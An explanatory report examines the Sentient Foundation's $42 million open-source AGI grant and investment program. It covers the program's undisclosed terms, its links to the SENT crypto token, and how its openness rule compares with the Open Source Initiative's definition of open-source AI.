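# The Sentient Foundation's $42 million program for open-source AGI

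## The June 2026 announcement and the terms it uses

The Open Source AGI Grant and Investment Program funds people who build open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit with ties to the AI and blockchain company Sentient, announced the program on June 23, 2026, and committed $42 million to it. Researchers, independent developers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and startups can all apply, some for grants and some for investment.

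The fullest account of the program found so far is a Chinese text of the Foundation's press release, *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* (2026), which the web portal China.com posted on June 29. The Foundation explains the sum with a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer works for millions of years on the answer to "life, the universe and everything" and produces 42, but nobody knows what the question was. The Foundation's own question is who will get to build AGI, use it and benefit from it. Because of the joke, the total is a poor guide to the underlying budget, and the Foundation may not have reached it by adding up project costs.

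The release lists four supporters: Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba; Franklin Templeton, an American asset manager; Princeton University; and the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Foundation expected to announce more in the following months. Professors at both universities were already among Sentient's core contributors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI platform Sentient raises $85M co-led by Peter Thiel’s Founder’s Fund* (2024).

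Sachi Kamiya, the Foundation's director of venture and growth, explained the program by saying that a few companies want to become "the OPEC of intelligence", a reference to the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates how much its members pump. In Kamiya's view, these companies would meter AI, set its price and decide who gets it.

### AGI, models, weights and tokens

AGI has no agreed definition. The crypto news outlet The Block, in *Top VCs reveal why they invested $85 million in AI-crypto startup Sentient*, described it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can and may go well beyond human ability in many areas. People who accept that wording still disagree about whether the standard is an average person or the best expert in each field, and about how to test for it. The Foundation offers no test. It also says the program is for people who build *and apply* AGI,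 which is odd if the term has its usual meaning, because no existing system is generally accepted as AGI.

In the release, the Foundation gives as examples Ollama and llama.cpp, two programs for running language models on one's own computer; LeRobot, a robotics toolkit; and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. These all belong to present-day AI, so "AGI" in the program's name is best read as a goal, and an applicant with a useful piece of ordinary AI software probably has as good a claim to the money as anyone.

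In AI, a model is a very large mathematical function. A language model takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers, which start out random and get useful values through training. A training program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips and weeks or months.

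Running the model is much cheaper than training it, because the weights stay fixed and a computer only has to do the arithmetic that turns a new input into an output. A small enough model will run on a laptop. The weights are the product of the developer's expensive training, and they fit in a file that anyone can copy. Whoever has that file can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further to change how it behaves.

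An open-weight model is one whose maker puts the weights online for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does. The weights of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on the owner's servers, and customers send requests and get answers on terms the owner can change or withdraw. "Open source" is an older term from ordinary software, where it means the freedom to use, study, modify and share a program. People disagree about how much a developer must publish before an AI model counts as open source, because releasing the weights alone does not disclose what data went into the model or how it was trained.

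The last term, crypto token, comes from the blockchain side of Sentient's business. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company controls the record. A crypto token is a unit on such a ledger. People can hold tokens, send them to each other and trade them for ordinary money, at a price that moves with demand, often sharply. CoinMarketCap's *What is Sentient (SENT)?* lists the uses of SENT, the Sentient network's token, as payments, incentives, governance (holders vote on decisions) and staking (holders lock up tokens for a time in exchange for rights or rewards). The Block counts 7.2 billion SENT in circulation out of a total supply of 34.4 billion, so about four fifths of the tokens are not yet in circulation.

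### What the Foundation did not disclose

The release gives the program's total but few other details about the money. It doesn't give the split between grants and investments, which affects what kind of program this is. The grants are non-dilutive, meaning that recipients give up no ownership, and the Foundation doesn't get the money back. An investment buys the Foundation a stake that could eventually return the money, possibly several times over. The announcement is consistent with two very different programs. If $38 million of the $42 million went into startups, the program would be a venture fund that also made a small amount of grants. If the proportions were reversed, it would be a fairly large charity for open-source developers.

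The announcement also doesn't give award sizes, not even a range or a ceiling. A developer who maintains a popular library alone can't tell whether $10,000 or $1 million is a sensible request.

The Foundation does not say over what period it will spend the $42 million. The sum would be a substantial annual budget for open-source work if spent in one year, but it comes to $8.4 million a year if spread over five. The Foundation calls the sum a commitment but does not say whether it already holds the money or expects to raise some of it.

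Other funders have published these figures. Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 projects that maintain biology software, an average of about $560,000 per project. The comparison is a little unfair because that fund had already chosen its winners and the Sentient Foundation was launching its program, but a launch announcement can still include a time frame and a typical award.

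The release gives the amount in US dollars and never mentions SENT, so recipients will presumably be paid in dollars. But the figure could also be the dollar value of tokens on a given day, and an organization close to a token project might well pay in tokens. The difference is large for recipients with expenses in dollars, because if the token's price halves before they can sell, so does the value of their grant. If many recipients sell at once, they will push the price down themselves.

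Payment in kind is another possibility, and it has a recent precedent. The AI data company Snorkel AI runs a $3 million grant program for open benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* explained that this figure is the estimated value of data services, computing credits and engineers' time, and that no cash changes hands. Computing credits can be worth a lot to someone training a model but much less to someone who needs a salary. Sentient's list of supporters includes a cloud company, so credits could count toward the $42 million, although nothing in the release indicates that they do.

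The four supporters' contributions are just as unclear. The Foundation writes only that the program has their support, which could mean money, computing, advice, a channel for finding applicants, or permission to use a name. Kamiya is the only person quoted in the release, and nobody from Alibaba Cloud, Franklin Templeton or either university describes a role in the program there. Until one of them does, the list is weak evidence of outside backing.

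### How much the press coverage adds

Two English-language outlets covered the announcement, and neither filled these gaps. The Next Web's *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (2026) came out on June 24, the day after the announcement. Nearly everything it reports about the program also appears in the Chinese release: the sum and the joke, the two kinds of funding, the rule that at least one critical component must stay open, the planned advisory council, the four supporters, Kamiya's remark about OPEC and the list of successful open projects. It mostly adds framing, with opening paragraphs on the concentration of AI in a few rich companies and a mention of Linux and Kubernetes, two pieces of open-source software that run much of the internet's infrastructure. It includes no comment from an independent researcher, another funder or a possible applicant.

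The article also leaves out details an applicant would want. The Foundation states only in the Chinese text that applications are open and that it reviews them on a rolling basis. The Chinese text is also the only one to spell out that grant recipients keep ownership of their work. Kamiya's remark about OPEC differs slightly too. In The Next Web it ends "We're making it air", as if the work were well under way, while in the Chinese text Kamiya hopes that intelligence will become as accessible as air.

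The second item, Open Source For You's *Sentient Launches $42M Fund To Power Open Source AGI*, is shorter, has no date and contains no new facts. It and The Next Web's article share distinctive wording that has no counterpart in the Chinese text, including the phrase "sustainable economic foundation". Open Source For You probably condensed The Next Web's article. Both could instead have worked from an English version of the release, but searches did not find one. In the Chinese text, the advisory council will help set funding priorities and keep the program responsive to the communities it serves. Open Source For You also gives the council a role in "governance".

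The Foundation calls the program one of the largest commitments dedicated to open-source AGI, and both outlets repeated this in their own voice without checking it against any other commitment. The claim is hard to refute because few funders earmark money for "open-source AGI" under that name. Among funders of open AI more broadly, $42 million is much less striking. Less than a month later, on the same site, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Current AI, a nonprofit backed by France, DeepMind and Salesforce, had $400 million committed.

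The Chinese text is promotional material. China.com ran it in a section for business notices, above a disclaimer that markets carry risk and that readers should not buy or sell based on the article. The pieces linked beneath it promote, among other things, a property developer and brands of anti-aging supplement. The text is still useful as a record of what the Foundation announced, but China.com did not vouch for its contents. When the Sentient Foundation (2026) announced its launch in February, The Block likewise carried the text under the label "press release", with a notice that it did not necessarily endorse the contents.

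So the three accounts are effectively one source. They establish that the Foundation made the announcement, when it did so, what sum it named and which organizations it listed, but they don't independently confirm that the money exists or that the four supporters have agreed to do anything specific.

### Awards since June

Searches of the web and the news up to early December 2026 found no grants or investments under the program, no members of the advisory council, and no program page. The Foundation may still have funded someone. The searches did not cover its own website, which is the most likely place for a list of recipients. A grant of a few thousand dollars to the maintainer of a software library rarely makes the news, and startups often keep early investments quiet for months. The program also reviews applications on a rolling basis, so there is no deadline after which a group of winners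 should appear.

Still, a fund of about this size can show results in five months. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the maker of ChatGPT, set June 15 as the date for reopening applications to a $50 million fund for American community organizations (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). On October 1 it published the names of all 163 recipients (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). That fund had the advantage of a first round in 2025, while the Sentient Foundation was four months old when it announced its program.

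## The foundation, the company and the SENT token

The Foundation has not disclosed where the $42 million comes from, so the next best evidence of its source is who runs the Foundation and what it owns. "Sentient" can mean the company Sentient Labs, which does research and builds products; the nonprofit Sentient Foundation, which announced the program; or the GRID, a network where people can connect their own AI models, software and data and charge for them in SENT. The three overlap a good deal. A public fact sheet names only the company's founders for any of them, and the staff of both organizations share one pool of SENT.

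### The company and its investors

Sentient Labs was founded in January 2024, according to Verdict, a business news site. That July the company announced that it had raised $85 million in a seed round, a startup's first substantial round of outside investment. Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, led the round with Pantera Capital and Framework Ventures, which both specialize in crypto. Verdict names 22 other investors and says there were several more. ChandlerZ reported in *Sentient announces token economics, how will the market price it?* (2026) that the sum was a record for a seed round in AI and crypto.

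The investors were funding a way to make money from open AI models. In a statement printed by SiliconANGLE, Joey Krug, a partner at Founders Fund, said that anyone can copy an open model without paying, which discourages people from making such models, and that Sentient was trying to fix this. Hack VC, one of the smaller investors, listed the planned sources of income in *Why We Were Early Investors in Sentient*: a premium service for businesses, a system that tracks the use of models and rewards their makers, and licenses that require users to credit Sentient.

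Two of the founders are academics. Pramod Viswanath is a professor of engineering at Princeton and co-invented Flash OFDM, which SiliconANGLE calls the technology behind the 4G wireless standard. Himanshu Tyagi is an associate professor at the Indian Institute of Science and applies information theory to cryptography and privacy, according to CoinDesk's *Sentient*. The third founder, Sandeep Nailwal, co-founded Polygon, a crypto network that helps the Ethereum blockchain handle more transactions.

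The Korean crypto exchange Coinone lists the AI studio Sensys as a fourth co-founder of Sentient. Sensys's founder, Kenzi Wang, also co-founded Symbolic Capital, one of the firms that invested in Sentient's seed round.

The $42 million is just under half of what Sentient Labs raised in 2024. The company could in principle have donated the money, but it had been spending its seed funding for almost two years by then, and its investors presumably expected the rest to go into the business.

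### The Foundation before and after its launch

The Foundation announced its launch on February 19, 2026, in a press release datelined Singapore, but it already existed by then. Coinone's *센티언트(SENT)* (2026), a fact sheet from January 20, lists the Sentient Foundation as a legal entity in Singapore, along with a Sentient Labs in the United States and a Sentient Labs Pte. Ltd. in Singapore. According to the same sheet, a foundation first issued the tokens on May 27, 2025. If that was the Sentient Foundation, it was at least a year old when it announced the $42 million.

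In January 2026 the Sentient Foundation's home page, *Advancing open-source AGI*, was already inviting applications for that year's grants and fellowships, which came with mentoring and a chance to speak at the Foundation's events. The June release does not mention these earlier grants. The $42 million may be entirely new money or may include sums the Foundation had already planned to give away.

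In the February release, the Sentient Foundation said that the company, Sentient Labs, would do the research and build the products. The Foundation would distribute grants, set safety standards, recruit universities and governments as advisers, and campaign for open AGI. It would also make sure that the company's work served the goal of open AGI, but the release describes no power it could use to enforce this, such as a seat on the company's board or a veto over its products.

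The Foundation and Sentient Labs are hard to separate in practice. For example, the February release credits ROMA, a framework for building AI agents, to Sentient Labs, while the January home page describes it as a project the Foundation had supported. By November the Foundation was listing ROMA among its own research projects.

Coinone's fact sheet lists where the nonprofit is registered but little else about its legal form. The Korean word it uses for all three bodies means only "legal entity", so it doesn't establish what type of entity the Foundation is or whether Singapore treats it as a charity.

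The Foundation's board is a bigger gap in the public record. The Foundation named no directors in either its launch release or its June announcement. Coinone's sheet lists the four co-founders as the key people for all three bodies, without separating the Foundation's leadership from the company's. Searches up to early December 2026 turned up no list of directors and no published accounts.

Some of this is probably on file. Singapore's company registry sells extracts that list a company's directors. Revolut, a financial app company, also links to a white paper for SENT of the type that EU crypto rules require. Such papers must identify the issuer and the people who manage it. A journalist or a careful applicant could likely find out who is on the board in an afternoon. The accounts are harder to get, and they matter more for this program because without them outsiders can't check whether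 the Foundation has $42 million.

### How SENT is divided

There are 34,359,738,368 SENT, or 2 to the power of 35. Like the 42 in the program's total, the number seems to have been chosen to appeal to programmers. A longer Coinone document, also titled *센티언트(SENT)* (2026) and dated January 16, contains Sentient's own plan, in Korean, for splitting the tokens into five pools. The last column of the table shows each pool's value at the token's price on June 22, the day before the Foundation announced its program.

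| Pool | Share | Tokens | Release | Value on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community programs and airdrops | 44% | 15.1 billion | 30% at launch, the rest over four years | $217 million |
| Ecosystem and research | 19.55% | 6.7 billion | 30% at launch, the rest over four years | $97 million |
| Team | 22% | 7.6 billion | Nothing for a year, then gradually | $109 million |
| Investors | 12.45% | 4.3 billion | Nothing for a year, then over four years | $61 million |
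| Public sale | 2% | 0.7 billion | All at launch | $10 million |

These are paper values, since nobody could sell billions of tokens at the day's price. The gradual release, called vesting, keeps insiders from selling everything as soon as trading starts. SENT began trading on exchanges in late January 2026, so the team's and investors' first tokens should unlock in late January 2027. The team's last tokens unlock six years after launch according to one of Coinone's documents and seven according to the other.

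The community pool pays for airdrops (free tokens for users), bounties and community grants. The ecosystem pool covers research, infrastructure and the Foundation's running costs. Sentient counts both pools and the public sale as the "community" share, 65.55% in all, even though the ecosystem pool helps fund the Foundation itself.

The team pool is for employees, founders and important contractors of both Sentient Labs and the Foundation. The nonprofit's staff, like the company's, therefore stand to gain if the price of SENT rises.

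The investors have not clearly made a profit so far. If the firms that invested the $85 million held the whole investor pool, their tokens on June 22 were worth $24 million less than they had put in. This comparison is rough because later investors may share the pool and the early ones may also own part of the company.

### What holders vote on

SENT holders get votes by staking their tokens. Stakers vote on the network's rewards, treasury spending, and major software upgrades. They can also stake on a particular model or agent, which directs more of the rewards to its makers and earns the stakers a return.

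The rewards are capped at 2% of the total supply a year and come out of the community pool, so paying them does not create tokens beyond the 34.4 billion. In the January plan, Sentient presents this system as its solution to the shortage of money for open-source AI. At the June 22 price, 2% of the supply was worth about $9.9 million, less than a quarter of the Foundation's $42 million program. The Foundation announced that program five months after the plan, which suggests that the rewards weren't enough.

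If the $42 million comes from the network's treasury, stakers should have a say in how it is spent under these rules. The June release mentions an advisory council but no vote by token holders. The money may come from another source, or the Foundation may control the treasury in practice and be leaving the voting for later. Yellow's *Sentient*, a profile by a crypto news site, warns that the Foundation may keep control of the treasury and of important settings for longer than holders expect, and that a few large holders could dominate the votes. Neither risk is unique to Sentient, since crypto networks often start under a foundation that promises to hand over power to holders.

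### If the money were SENT: a hypothetical example

The Foundation has not said that it will pay for the program with tokens. But the token plan sets aside SENT for grants, and the Foundation draws on SENT for its own costs, so it is useful to know how many tokens $42 million would equal.

On June 22 one SENT cost $0.01437, according to FXEmpire's *Sentient (SENT) Profile & Statistics*. At that price, $42 million equals about 2.92 billion SENT, which is 8.5% of all the tokens that exist and about 40% of the 7.24 billion that FXEmpire counted as in circulation. The circulating tokens had a market value of $104 million.

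The 40% may be somewhat too high. Under the token plan, 30% of the community pool, 30% of the ecosystem pool and the whole public sale became available at launch, together 21.065% of the supply, or 7.24 billion tokens. FXEmpire's June count matches that launch-day figure. The plan would have freed another 318 million tokens every month since then, for a total of about 8.8 billion by June 22, and $42 million would be a third of their value. The trackers may not have updated their count, or the Foundation may have kept the newly freed tokens. CoinDesk evidently counts differently, since it showed 9.1 billion in circulation in late October.

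The ecosystem pool alone could not have covered the $42 million program on that day. Under the same schedule, about 2.5 billion of its tokens had unlocked. Even if the Foundation had spent none of them, they would have been worth about $36 million. The Foundation would have had to wait for more tokens to unlock or use part of the community pool.

Somebody would also have to sell the tokens for dollars. Buyers on an exchange post bids, which are offers to buy a certain amount at a certain price. A seller gets the highest bid first, then the next highest, so the price falls as the sale goes on. It falls faster when there is less money bid at each price.

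SENT has little liquidity. CoinGecko's *Sentient* listed ten markets in mid-November 2026, with bids within 2% of the current price totaling about $1.3 million. Selling that much SENT at once would lower the price by 2%. The program's $42 million is 33 times as large. If bids were equally dense at lower prices, raising that amount would lower the price by about two thirds and require selling roughly 4 billion tokens.

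That calculation is crude, and an actual sale could go better or worse. New buyers might bid if the token looked cheap. Existing buyers might also withdraw their bids as soon as they noticed such a large seller, as buyers often do in a falling market.

The Foundation would be foolish to sell everything at once, though, and a grant program doesn't require it. Traders exchanged about $10.4 million worth of SENT in the 24 hours before FXEmpire recorded its price. A seller who limited sales to a twentieth of that volume could raise $42 million in a little under three months if the price held, and a program that lasted several years could sell far more slowly. The sales would still put steady pressure on the price, on top of the tokens that unlock every month.

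The latest price found, from CoinGecko in mid-November, was about $0.0169, which was 17% higher than on the day before the announcement. At that price, $42 million would be worth 2.5 billion SENT. According to Invezz's *Sentient (SENT)*, the token peaked at $0.048 on January 31, and it had fallen 70% by June 22. It later fell as low as $0.0113. A developer who received $100,000 in SENT at the June 22 price and kept it would have had about $79,000 at the low point and $117,000 in mid-November.

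### The claim to be neutral

At its launch, the Foundation promised to be a "neutral, transparent steward" of open AGI. A neutral steward would treat a project that competes with Sentient's network the same as one that joins it. If the program's supporters were independent of Sentient, applicants could also treat their support as some evidence of how outsiders judge the program.

At least two of the four supporters are not independent in that sense, because Princeton and the Indian Institute of Science employ two of Sentient's founders. The simplest explanation for their appearance on the list is that the founders arranged it, though both universities may well have good reasons of their own to back open AI. Listing "Princeton University" as a supporter could also mean anything from a decision by the administration to a project in one professor's lab.

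The asset manager Franklin Templeton seems to have invested in Sentient. Invezz reproduces a January 26, 2026, headline from the crypto news service PANews, according to which Sentient announced the firm as a strategic investor. The longest account found, BitcoinWorld's *Franklin Templeton’s Strategic Investment in Sentient AI Ignites New Era* (2026), is a poor source because it gives no amount and dates the confirmation to July 15, 2025, half a year before Sentient's announcement. Searches found no statement by Franklin Templeton.

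The investment is probably real, since a large regulated firm would likely object if a crypto project falsely named it as an investor. Whether Franklin Templeton bought shares, tokens or both is unknown. If it holds SENT, it benefits from anything that makes the token more popular, including a well-publicized grant program.

Alibaba Cloud does not appear on the published lists of seed-round investors and has no reported connection to the founders. It sells computing power to AI developers, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to be involved.

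Some evidence suggests that the program is not designed only to recruit for Sentient's network. In the June release, the Foundation does not require applicants to join the GRID or use SENT, and it would probably have asked for more in return if it only wanted recruits. Nearly all the outside projects it praises there, including Ollama and DeepSeek, became popular without Sentient's help. The awards will be better evidence once the Foundation publishes them.

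On November 10, 2026, the Sentient Foundation (2026) announced that it had hired Julie Belião as vice president of product. She had held the same position at Mozilla.ai, an AI company owned by the maker of the Firefox browser, and worked at Google before that. She will focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better, and on model provenance, which means establishing where a model came from.

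In February the Foundation described itself as a steward and left research and products to Sentient Labs. In the November release, it is a "nonprofit research organization" that develops open-source tools and infrastructure and wants to turn its research into practical tools for developers and businesses. It now has its own products to promote, and some grant applicants will be building alternatives to them, though a foundation in this position can still award grants fairly.

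## What a project must keep open to qualify

A project can keep most of its technology closed and still qualify for the Foundation's money if the applicant shows that at least one critical component is openly available and contributes materially to the project's value and adoption. This rule comes from the Chinese text of the press release, *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展*, where the Foundation adds that applicants don't have to open every part of their technology. The release does not define "critical", "openly available" or "materially".

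The English accounts word the rule differently from the Chinese text, and the differences could determine whether a borderline project qualifies. In The Next Web's version, the open part must contribute to "adoption, innovation, or ecosystem growth", so any one of the three is enough, while the Chinese text requires both value and adoption. The English versions also suggest that the part must stay open. The Next Web says it "remains" open, and Open Source For You says applicants "must keep" it open. The Chinese text says only that the part must be open, which would let an applicant close it soon after applying. The Chinese text is probably the closest of the three to what the Foundation wrote, but it may be a translation from English, so one verb can't settle whether the part must stay open.

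### What the terms could mean

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that runs on a closed model, but publishes its website's code. The website is critical in the sense that customers can't reach the chatbot without it, though a competent programmer could rebuild it in a few days. If "critical" means the part a competitor would struggle to replace, the company fails the test, because that part is the model.

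"Openly available" could mean only that people can download something for free, whatever the license lets them do with it. Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models, but its license bans some uses and requires the largest companies to ask for permission first. Other companies publish source code that anyone can read but that competitors may not use to run a rival service. If a developer posts code with no license at all, copyright law in most countries still reserves the right to copy and change it. All of this material is openly available in the everyday sense, but programmers would not normally call it open source.

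The "materially" requirement is hardest for new projects to meet. The program is partly for researchers who have just started a library, but they have no adoption to show, unlike the maintainer of a library with 50,000 users. Reviewers will presumably accept a plausible forecast instead, which is much harder to check.

The Foundation does not say who judges whether a project meets these requirements, but its own staff probably do. Its advisory council, which it was still assembling in June, will help set funding priorities, which is different from ruling on applications.

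The rule is only a minimum, though. The Foundation also rates applications on openness, technical capability, effect on the wider ecosystem and long-term potential, so a fully open project may well beat one that barely qualifies. The Foundation has not published how much weight each criterion carries.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The best-known stricter standard comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that decides which software licenses count as open source. In October 2024 it released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which requires developers to grant the four usual open-source freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it.

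The definition also lists what a developer must release so that people can exercise those freedoms. The weights must be available on terms that OSI has approved. The developer must also publish the complete source code for training and running the system, including the data-filtering code and training settings, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

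To meet this last requirement, developers must describe all the data and explain where it came from and how they selected, labeled and filtered it. They must also list any data that is public or that other parties supply, including for a fee, and say where to find it. They don't have to publish the data itself, so a company that trained a model on hospital records could keep the records private and still comply, as long as it described them fully.

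In an early draft, the Open Source Initiative wrote that the information "may include" the data sets used and where they came from, but the corresponding list in version 1.0 begins with "must include".

Like the Foundation, OSI applies its test to single components as well as whole systems, but the results differ. A developer who publishes only the weights has not released "open source weights" in OSI's sense, because OSI also requires the data information and the code that produced the weights. Under the Foundation's rule, the weights alone would almost certainly be enough to qualify.

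### Whether developers must publish the training data

The most disputed part of the definition is the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) decision not to require the training data itself. Developers of ordinary open-source software must share the source code because programmers prefer to work on it, and the finished program is nearly impossible to edit. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, OSI argues that training data is not the equivalent of source code because, although the data matters for studying a model, people can modify a trained model without it by training the finished weights further on new examples.

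In the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum thread under *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024), a critic argued that the definition has to require the training data. The critic compared training to compiling, the step that turns source code into a finished program. Developers select, filter and deduplicate the data and then "compile" it into a model, so on this view the data is the source. The critic also pointed out that OSI accepts that data is essential for studying a system, which is one of the four freedoms.

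The second argument is the stronger one. Researchers need the training text itself, not just a description of it, to check whether it contained a benchmark's questions or to retrain the model without a particular source. OSI's position is more convincing for everyday modification, where people work from the weights. A data requirement would also exclude any model trained on private medical records, even if its developer released everything else. A separate label for models with published data would avoid much of this conflict, but the two sides disagree about who can use the term "open source".

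Even people who explain the definition disagree on what it requires. In training slides, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for offices that manage organizations' open-source software, summarized the data requirement as a complete list of the data plus "the actual dataset, when allowed". That is stricter than the definition, which lets a developer keep a dataset private even if the law would allow its release.

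FOSS Force (2025) reported that Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens still opposed the definition a year after its release. Brock runs OpenUK, a British industry group for open technology, and Perens wrote the original definition of open-source software. Besides objecting to the lack of a data requirement, critics commonly argue that the term "open source" should not apply to AI at all and that stretching it to AI would leave it meaning very little, according to FOSS Force. OSI replied that version 1.0 was a starting point and could change later.

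The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has not changed its definition of open-source AI so far. In OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), two of its staff reviewed the definition's first ten months and discussed what should come next. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a notice for a conference session that year, promised news of recommendations to OSI's board toward an updated version. In November 2026, OSI announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future. Its website still listed version 1.0 on December 1, when OSI posted *ATO 2026* (2026), a notice about a talk on the state of open-source AI.

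### Grades of openness

The OSI definition is pass/fail, so a developer who publishes nearly everything can fail just as one who publishes nothing does. The Model Openness Framework, a paper from March 2024, divides a model release into more than a dozen parts and sorts releases into three classes by how open they are. The parts that count toward a class must have an open license.

The lowest class, Class III ("Open Model"), covers the model's architecture and final weights, along with documents that describe the model, its test results and its data. Class II ("Open Tooling") adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I ("Open Science") adds the training data, the code that prepared it, and the weights saved at intermediate stages of training. OSI based the checklist in its early draft on this framework.

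Grades would suit the Foundation, which already rates applications by how open they are. It could, for example, publish the class of each model it funds or promise extra credit for Class I. But the framework covers only models, and many likely applicants write software that runs or connects models. The older definition of open-source software is the natural test for that software.

### How the two standards treat seven cases

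The table applies the one-component rule and OSI's standards to the four outside projects the Foundation praised in June, two invented cases, and OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For the real projects, it uses their 2025 licenses. Developers can change licenses between versions, so applicants building on one of these projects should check the current text.

| Case | What is open | One-component rule | OSI standards |
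|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | All its code (MIT license) | Passes | Passes as software |
| Ollama | The main program (MIT); its paid online service is closed | Passes | The program passes as software |
| LeRobot | Its code (Apache 2.0) | Passes | The code passes; each model needs its own check |
| DeepSeek's R1 model | Weights (MIT), but not the training data or full training code | Passes | Fails |
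| OLMo | Weights and code (Apache 2.0), training data (open data license) | Passes | Passes |
| Startup with a closed model and an open developer kit | The kit | Could pass | Only the kit passes |
| Open interface to a closed service | The interface's description | Unclear | The service fails |

The MIT and Apache licenses are short, permissive and approved by OSI. They let people use, change and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notices.

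Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama need to be assessed separately from the models they run. Ollama is open source, but it can run Llama models, which are not, and the program's license doesn't change the model's. Some of DeepSeek's smaller versions of R1 also carry Meta's license conditions, because DeepSeek made them by training Llama models further.

The two standards clearly differ on DeepSeek. It has published R1's weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to train and run its models, which has been enough for thousands of developers to build on its work. It has not described its training data in nearly the detail that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires. R1 might not even meet Class III of the Model Openness Framework, which requires a proper description of the data. OLMo, by contrast, was among the few models that passed when OSI tested its definition on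 existing systems. OSI counts an initial list of qualifying systems among the main results of the drafting process.

The most troublesome case for the Foundation is the developer kit, a package of code that helps programmers connect their own software to the startup's model. A kit can bring in many customers and so contribute to adoption, which is all that The Next Web's version of the rule requires. But if the startup switches off its servers, people who downloaded the kit can no longer use it to reach the model.

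An open interface gives outsiders even less code, but it can be useful. The interface is the format in which programs send requests to a service and receive answers. If its owner lets anyone copy the format, other people can build services that accept the same requests, and customers can switch without rewriting their software. For example, llama.cpp accepts requests in the format OpenAI designed for its own models. This makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI, although its models remain closed.

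The Foundation cites llama.cpp, LeRobot, Ollama and DeepSeek as proof that developers can keep key components open and still win users all over the world. The examples support that claim, but they are poor evidence for a rule this loose because all four release far more than it requires. llama.cpp and LeRobot publish essentially all their code, and Ollama and DeepSeek give away the part that made them popular. The Foundation also lists its own OML models, which are "open" in yet another sense, since their makers can track use and charge for it.

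### Flexibility and openwashing

According to The Next Web, the Foundation says it keeps the rule loose because open-source AI needs the flexibility to compete with proprietary AI. It doesn't explain there how the flexibility helps, but the usual argument is commercial. If a startup gives away everything it makes, a large cloud company can offer the same product at a lower price because it didn't pay to develop it. The startup needs something to sell that others can't easily copy, such as a hosted service or extra features for businesses. Requiring complete openness would exclude many of the companies the Foundation wants to invest in.

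This is a good argument for letting companies keep some parts closed, but not for requiring only one open part or for not specifying which part it must be.

Critics use "openwashing" to mean presenting a product as open when the parts that matter are closed, much as "greenwashing" means presenting a polluting product as clean. A startup with a closed model and an open developer kit could accept money from the Open Source AGI program and then advertise that the program had chosen it. The advertisement would be true, but most readers would conclude that the model was open source. If FOSS Force's critics think that OSI's definition waters down the term, they are unlikely to prefer a rule that a developer kit might satisfy.

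The danger is still hypothetical because the Foundation has not announced any recipients. If it takes its existing openness criterion seriously, it could reject every such startup.

Another funder has a narrower preference. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) announced $10 million in grants for American nonprofits that want a say in how people build and use AI. Among projects that rely on AI models, the funder gives priority to those using open-weight or open-source models over closed ones. This preference differs from the Foundation's test because it concerns the models that applicants use, but it specifies which component should be open. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" models, which the Foundation's rule does not.

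### A rule that would separate the cases

The Foundation could fix most of these problems by requiring that the open component carry a license that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and that it be useful without any closed service from the applicant.

llama.cpp, Ollama, LeRobot and OLMo would pass easily. DeepSeek's R1 would also pass, because people can run the weights on their own machines under the MIT license, and the Foundation evidently wants to count DeepSeek as a success. The developer kit and the open interface would fail. The first condition would also exclude models with licenses like Llama's, which the Foundation might regret, since a great deal of open work builds on them.

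A company with a closed model might publish an excellent library for training models, which outsiders could use without dealing with the company. The library would qualify, and probably should, because the public gets something valuable. But the company could still let people think that its model was open. To prevent this, the Foundation could require recipients to name the open component whenever they mention the award, as in "the Sentient Foundation funded our open-source training library."

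### If a company later closes its open part

Software companies have often released their code openly, then restricted it once they had customers. HashiCorp did this in August 2023 with Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud servers, when it moved new versions to a license that stops competitors from using the code in rival products. The older versions stayed open, and within weeks a group of companies and developers copied the last open version and began to develop it separately. Their version is now called OpenTofu.

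Open licenses make such a rescue possible because a company can't easily take back what it has already released. Permissions under the Apache license are explicitly irrevocable. The MIT license doesn't contain that word, but people generally treat it as irrevocable too. The company can still stop publishing updates, in which case the public's copy will slowly go out of date.

That is a bigger loss for AI models than for most software. Volunteers can maintain a copied program in their spare time, but they would need a lot of money for chips to train the next generation of a large model. How much they can do also depends on what the developer published. Another group could use OLMo's data and code to repeat the training and improve on it. A group with only DeepSeek's weights could adapt the existing model but would have to work out much of the original process. This is probably the best practical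 argument for OSI's stricter standard, since the extra material matters most once the original developer stops sharing.

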